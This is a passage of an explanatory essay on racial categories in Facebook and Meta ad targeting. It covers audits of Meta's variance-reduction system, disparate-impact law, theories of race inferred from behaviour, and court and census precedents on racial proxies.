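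Imana and colleagues bought pairs of advertisements that were identical except for a housing label on one, which switched the system on. The advertisements were actually for things like golf, a hair product and university courses, and the audiences came from North Carolina's voter list. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

This result is partly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences the system had produced, which makes those audiences look close to the target. They also had another check. Their uploaded lists were half Black and half White, but Facebook matched more of the White voters to accounts, leaving audiences that were about 43% Black. The system delivered advertisements to audiences that were 42% Black on average. The change was clearest for the hair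 product, whose audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

Across all 36 pairs, including those that tested gender, switching the system on reduced the number of people reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement. For a job or a flat, that would be a questionable kind of fairness, since the people the system was meant to help could hear about fewer opportunities.

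The settlement measures variance by how often Meta shows an advertisement, not by how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could show a job advertisement to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times, and the gender variance would be zero.

The system was also weaker where no court required it. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as employment or credit, its audience was still 55–60% Black. They tested only one advertisement this way, on three audiences, but the difference from the result under the housing label was large.

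The loss of reach seems avoidable. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most of their tests, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. This method is even more openly race-conscious, since somebody has to sort the audience by race before the campaigns start.

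Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, suggests instead that platforms ask users what they want to see about economic opportunities, and rely on the answers rather than on their own estimates of relevance. This fits Phan and Wark's diagnosis better than Meta's system, which leaves personalisation in place and corrects its results. A user who asks to see job advertisements no longer depends on what similar people clicked. Users' requests could still differ by race, but users would at least have chosen what they asked for.

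### The law and the end of court oversight

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a trait such as race, from *disparate impact*, a practice that burdens one group more whether or not anyone intended it. Leaving race out of the data helps a company answer a charge of disparate treatment, but it doesn't answer a charge of disparate impact. Zang explains that the company must then show that the practice serves a business necessity, and that it can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

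In 2019 HUD proposed a rule that would have let a company accused of disparate impact in housing defend its model by showing that it did not rely on close proxies for protected traits such as race. Special Ad Audiences might well have qualified for this defense, despite the skew that Zang measured. HUD dropped the wording from its final rule in 2020 after public criticism.

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private plaintiffs could still sue under the Fair Housing Act, because the order left in place both the Act and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims under it.

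The settlement with Meta was temporary too. In January 2023 the Justice Department said that court oversight would run through 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets. Meta's ordinary restrictions on advertisers are separate and remained in place after that date. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published policies, recorded a minor edit to Meta's rules on housing, employment and financial advertisements in September 2026.

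### Can neutral data produce racial inequality?

In a 2022 post, Wark criticised a common explanation of algorithmic discrimination, that unequal societies produce bad data, which then produce bad results. Wark thinks this explanation lets the systems that process the data "off the hook", and argued that "otherwise-neutral data" can also produce unequal outcomes. Whether this argument works depends on what "neutral" means.

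Wark is right in the sense that the data can be accurate and free of prejudice. Someone who likes a gospel choir's page has done nothing prejudiced, and Facebook has recorded the like correctly. But if Black users are more likely to like the page, a group built from such likes will be disproportionately Black. Correcting the data would not help, because it may contain no errors.

If "neutral" means unconnected with race, the claim fails, because even a clever algorithm can't recover information that isn't there.

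But data can look unconnected with race when someone checks one item at a time. Suppose half of Black users and half of White users like a cooking page, and the same is true of a football page. Knowing whether someone likes one of these pages doesn't help predict their race. If every Black user likes either both pages or neither, though, and every White user likes exactly one, then the two pages together identify everyone's race. Real data are never this tidy, but machine learning is good at finding such combinations, so a company that checks its variables one at a time could miss a proxy made of several.

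Wark is also right that the system matters as well as the data. When Imana and colleagues advertised their hair product, they drew both audiences at random from the same voter list, and Meta had the same kinds of information about the people in each. The audience went from mostly Black to mostly White because Meta changed how it bid.

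## What "race" means when it is inferred from behaviour

Zang checked Facebook's groups against what voters had said about their own race. This comparison treats race as something settled that software can match well or badly. Phan and Wark are less sure, and they put "race" in quotation marks in their title to point to what they call its "ongoing contestability". People disagree about whether race has any basis in biology or culture, and institutions keep rejecting it as a way of classifying people and then reintroducing it. Facebook avoided the word but sorted people into three groups with names like those on a census form.

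### Asking what race is used to do

Wendy Chun calls her approach "race and/as technology". She rejects the idea that race is purely biological or purely cultural. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, she treats race as a form of mediation that people have used to draw the line between biology and culture differently at different times. She therefore asks about the "utility" of race "regardless of its essence". As Phan and Wark read her, this involves asking how technical methods help to establish the supposed truth about someone's race and what people then do with that truth.

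A biologist and a sociologist who disagree about what race is can still agree that a category keeping Black tenants out of a building serves a purpose racial categories have long served. Facebook's reply that an affinity was not a race addressed what race is, so it did not answer Chun's question about how such categories are used.

However, the approach doesn't say which uses are racial. Landlords also turn away smokers and students, and we recognise the exclusion of Black tenants as racial partly because we already know whom the word "Black" refers to. This is hardly a problem for Facebook's three categories, because we can tell from their names that using them to exclude people is racial. But when software has put together a group that nobody has named, the omission matters a great deal.

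### From "race" to "ethnic affinity"

Phan and Wark argue that Facebook got away from the word "race" in two moves. It replaced "race" with "ethnic", and then added "affinity".

After the Second World War, scientists and officials who wanted to distance their fields from racism began to replace "race" with "ancestry", "ethnic origin" or even "ethnic constitutional factor". Emma Kowal and Elizabeth Watt, whom Phan and Wark cite, warn that dropping the word may only shift the old biological ideas onto new terms and make their effects "more difficult to track". Phan and Wark focus on what a company gains from the milder word, which let Facebook present its categories as a service to diversity. They don't try to say where race ends and ethnicity begins.

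"Affinity" is harder to define. Anthropologists use it for ties made by marriage rather than blood. The sociologist Laura Mamo uses "affinity-ties" to describe how lesbian couples choose sperm donors with a future child in mind. The couples in her study often picked a donor of the same race as the mother-to-be because they expected a family to look alike. Race can evidently still shape a relationship that was meant to go beyond biology.

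The feminist theorist Donna Haraway used "affinity" as a political term. She objected to movements built on a shared identity, such as womanhood, because they left out women whose lives did not fit that identity. She proposed "conscious coalition" based on affinity instead, in which people who differ decide to act together.

Like members of Haraway's coalitions, people in Facebook's groups did not need a common ancestry. Phan and Wark write that they were linked by "a shared potentiality of clicks". But nobody in the African American affinity group had decided to join it, and members could not act together because they didn't know who the others were. In its tutorial for marketers, Facebook defined affinity partly as "a similarity of characteristics", which is broad enough to cover ethnicity, so it is hard to see what Facebook was ruling out when it insisted in the tutorial that affinity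 was not ethnicity. Facebook also said that the groups did not refer to "genetic makeup", but this separates them only from a biological idea of race.

### Two trailers for one film

*Straight Outta Compton* tells the story of the hip hop group N.W.A., whose members included Ice Cube and Dr. Dre. Its marketing is a useful test case because Universal used the affinity categories as Facebook intended, and nobody lost the chance to see the film.

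Doug Neil, who ran digital marketing at Universal, explained the campaign at the South by Southwest festival. He said the "general population", meaning people who were neither African American nor Hispanic, did not know N.W.A. They knew Ice Cube as an actor and Dr. Dre as the face of Beats headphones, so the trailer for this audience was about the rise of those two men and did not mention the group. Universal assumed that African Americans already knew N.W.A., so the trailer for them opened with the group's name.

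Phan and Wark watched two trailers and thought familiarity did not fully explain the difference between them. The one they identify as the general trailer used the slogan "The World's Most Dangerous Group" and focused on guns and clashes with the police, presenting N.W.A. as the source of danger. The other used the line "In the most dangerous place in America, their voices changed the world" and showed the police beating of Rodney King and the riots that followed in Los Angeles. It presented the musicians as leaders who lived with danger and protested through their art.

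Phan and Wark count both trailers as racialisation, drawing on the critic bell hooks's work on how consumer culture sells racial difference. On their reading, the first trailer offered White viewers a stereotype of violent Black men as a thrill. The second sold Black resistance back to Black people, while Facebook sold those same people to Universal as an audience. Unlike the complaint about housing advertisements, this one doesn't depend on anyone missing out on something valuable. It is closer to Hellman's view that discrimination is wrong because it demeans people.

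However, Phan and Wark don't establish that the trailers they compare are the versions Universal showed on Facebook. They took them from YouTube, where one was labelled the "global trailer" and the other the "red band trailer", meaning it was rated R. They suggest that the global trailer left out the group's full name, which includes a racial slur, to spare the feelings of White viewers. They also note that only the red band trailer has a crowd chanting "fuck tha police". But a studio would have reason to keep strong language out of a trailer for general release whoever was watching. The rating can't explain why one slogan called the group dangerous and the other called the place dangerous, but without the Facebook versions it is hard to know how much of that contrast reached the two audiences.

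Studios ordinarily cut several trailers for a film, and it makes sense to introduce N.W.A. differently to people who have never heard of them. That explains why there were two trailers, but not why Universal used an ethnic category to decide who saw which. An interest in N.W.A. or hip hop would have been a better guide to familiarity. Universal's method could show the beginners' trailer to a White fan who had owned the records since 1988, and the fans' trailer to a Black user who listened only to gospel. Universal was guessing what people knew from the group it took them to belong to. That is racialisation in a fairly plain sense, though a mild one, whichever trailers Phan and Wark watched.

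### A second "truth" of race

Phan and Wark's boldest claim is that machine learning can establish "an other 'truth' of race", grounded in people's "behavioural affines", the users who behave like them. They say the resulting categories do more than copy older racial ones. An advertiser who targets a Black neighbourhood starts from an existing community, whereas Facebook assembled a group from individual clicks. They add that the older kind of race persists alongside the new one.

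Inferring race from behaviour could mean that software has a new way of deciding who belongs to a race we already know, or that it creates races that did not exist before. The affinity categories are good evidence for the first but poor evidence for the second, because Facebook named all three after existing groups.

Phan and Wark push towards the second meaning in *Racial Formations as Data Formations* (2021), a commentary for the journal *Big Data & Society*. They start from an argument that the sociologist Paul Gilroy made in the 1990s. Gilroy thought that new ways of imaging the body should let people give up the idea of race, because all bodies are the same at the scale of an MRI scan. Phan and Wark don't quite endorse this, since old forms of racism tend to persist. But they take from Gilroy the idea that race depends on the techniques people use to represent it, so a new technique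 can change what race is.

Gilroy's hope has not been borne out. Alana Lentin (2018), in *the future is here revealing algorithmic racism*, observes that digital technology has encouraged a turn to genomic thinking, which seems to "cement racial certainties". Looking deeper into the body gave some people new reasons to believe in race. But this still supports the point that Phan and Wark borrow, because a change of technique again altered how people thought about race.

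Phan and Wark call the present arrangement a "post-visual regime". Facial recognition still classifies people by how they look, but large-scale data processing works on things nobody can see, such as patterns in millions of likes, and its effects are often invisible too. They adapt the term "racial formation", which the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant made influential. They write that data processing "doesn't just reproduce existing racial formations"; it "produces new ones".

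Phan and Wark's example doesn't go that far. They say that with enough data, people can be racialised through "'proxy' indicators of race, like taste, interests, or location". An indicator of race has to indicate some race, and if that race is already an established category, the software is inferring the same category from different data.

Phan and Wark develop the idea further in *Race, by Proxy*, a chapter in the open-access collection *Global Governance by Data*. They had finished it by 2024, and Cambridge University Press published it in July 2026. According to its abstract, racism in algorithmic culture "is a problem of proxies". Race comes about through "latent associations between features of data", links that an algorithm finds without anyone having specified them, and the software doesn't read it from someone's appearance or genes. The article mostly treated a proxy as a stand-in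 for race, but in the chapter the chain of substitutions is how race itself works. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask, as Zang did, how accurately a proxy matches someone's real race. Yet without such a comparison, nobody could have shown that Facebook's categories picked out Black or Hispanic users.

### How courts and census-takers decided race

In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* (2026), Fanna Gamal, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, agrees with much of this. She argues that companies can build new classes of people out of data and treat them unequally, and she cites Phan and Wark when she writes that Meta's groups operate "in a virtually identical way as race". But her history makes the method look much older.

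In 1920 a federal court in Oregon ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India who had served in the US military, could become a citizen. The law allowed only White people and people of African birth or descent to naturalise. The government appealed, and the appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood, born at Amritsar, Punjab, India" was a White person. The judges were using caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace as proxies for race. In 1923 the Supreme Court relied on appearance instead, ruling that Thind was not White on the ground that anyone could see the difference.

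Census-takers in the late nineteenth century used a method closer to Facebook's, inferring race from behaviour and from the company someone kept. They were told to record people of mixed White and Native American descent as White if they lived with White people and had the "habits of life" of White people, and as Indian if they lived among Indians.

Wark has said that personalisation is new because it categorises people by preferences, such as their interest in certain foods or languages, instead of by how they look. But the census instructions show that officials did not always go by looks. Gamal sees traits such as ancestry, hair texture and place of residence as more than correlates of race, because courts and officials built the racial categories out of them.

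Facebook's labelling differs from earlier racial classification in who decides, how much they know and whether anyone can argue with them. A census-taker could consider a few facts about a household, while Facebook could use thousands of signals and revise its guess after every click. Thind knew what the judges were deciding, could argue his side and could read their reasons, whereas a Facebook user might never have learned that the label existed. The term "post-visual" is useful here because Phan and Wark warn that people will struggle to contest categories they cannot see. But the stakes were often lower for the Facebook user, since an affinity label often decided only which film trailer someone saw, while Thind's case was about citizenship.

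### No neutral rule for proxies

If so many traits correlate with race, someone has to decide which of them a company may use. Gamal looked for a rule in American court decisions and didn't find one.

In *Rice v. Cayetano*, the Supreme Court considered a Hawaiian election in which only descendants of people living on the islands in 1778 could vote. This rule matched race only loosely. A White person with one such ancestor in sixty-four could vote, while a Polynesian whose ancestors had all lived elsewhere could not. The Court still held that ancestry was a proxy for race. In a later case, however, Justice Clarence Thomas took a loose match as grounds for calling laws race-neutral. He treated laws passed to help "freedmen" after the Civil War as race-neutral because some Black Americans had never been enslaved.

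Lower courts have drawn other distinctions. In *Williams v. Dart*, a sheriff in Chicago kept people in jail after judges had granted them bail, and about four in five of those held were Black. The appeals court accepted that neighbourhood and arrest history could plausibly be proxies for race, but said nobody had explained how the criminal charge could be one. Another appeals court ruled against a Black woman who lost a job offer because she would not cut off her locks. It reasoned that a hairstyle, unlike hair texture, can be changed, but people can also change their neighbourhood, which the *Williams* court accepted as a plausible proxy.

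Some of this inconsistency is unsurprising, because the cases involved different laws and different stages of a lawsuit. Gamal's main point still holds, which is that a correlation can show how closely a trait follows race, but not how close is too close or whether there is a good reason to use the trait anyway. She argues that these are moral and political judgements, and that software developers now make many of them in private.

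Some economists hope to avoid the question with statistics. They first train a model with race included, so that it can separate the effect of race from the effects of other factors, such as neighbourhood. They then give everyone the same average value for race when the model makes predictions. Gamal objects that race can't be separated from neighbourhood when officials have used neighbourhood to decide people's race. This seems too strong as a statistical claim, since a researcher can ask people their race and measure how it varies with their address. But the method can't show whether the remaining effect of neighbourhood is free of racial discrimination in a city shaped by segregation.

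### When would a new group be racial?

Suppose a lender's software finds that people who charge their phones at night and type slowly tend to miss payments, so it charges them more for loans. These people come from every known race in the usual proportions and have never thought of themselves as a group. Has the software created a race?

Gamal offers two tests for whether a constructed group is a racial proxy, and they give different answers. Under one, a group is a racial proxy if a company builds it to distribute resources unequally. The slow typists would count, and so would almost any audience for a housing advertisement, including "parents with toddlers", her example of a Facebook category. Excluding parents from a flat can be illegal in the United States, but the law treats it as discrimination against families, and calling it racial would blur a useful distinction.

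Under her other, narrower test, a process is racial when someone assigns people a group status, based on traits "regarded as unchangeable and inherent", in order to rank them. The slow typists don't meet this test, because anyone can learn to type faster and nobody thinks slow typing is inherited. Facebook's groups also fit it awkwardly. Phan and Wark stress how fluid such groups are, and Facebook told marketers that its tools "don't hold anything constant". The African American affinity category comes closest to meeting the test, largely because advertisers connected it with a race that people already regarded as inherited.

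The narrower test is better because it allows for a new race without counting every mailing list as one. Suppose employers, insurers and schools all buy the lender's score. Children start life with their parents' score because they share a household, and people begin to talk about low scorers as a type who are born that way. The group would then have much in common with a race, even if its members looked nothing alike. Neither Gamal nor Phan and Wark describe a real group that has gone this far, and Gamal writes that the consequences of such groupings are "yet unknown".

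The slow typists would have a grievance long before that point. They pay more because of what strangers with similar habits did, and they may never find out why. But they would have to persuade a court that they were a race before a law against racial discrimination could help them much.
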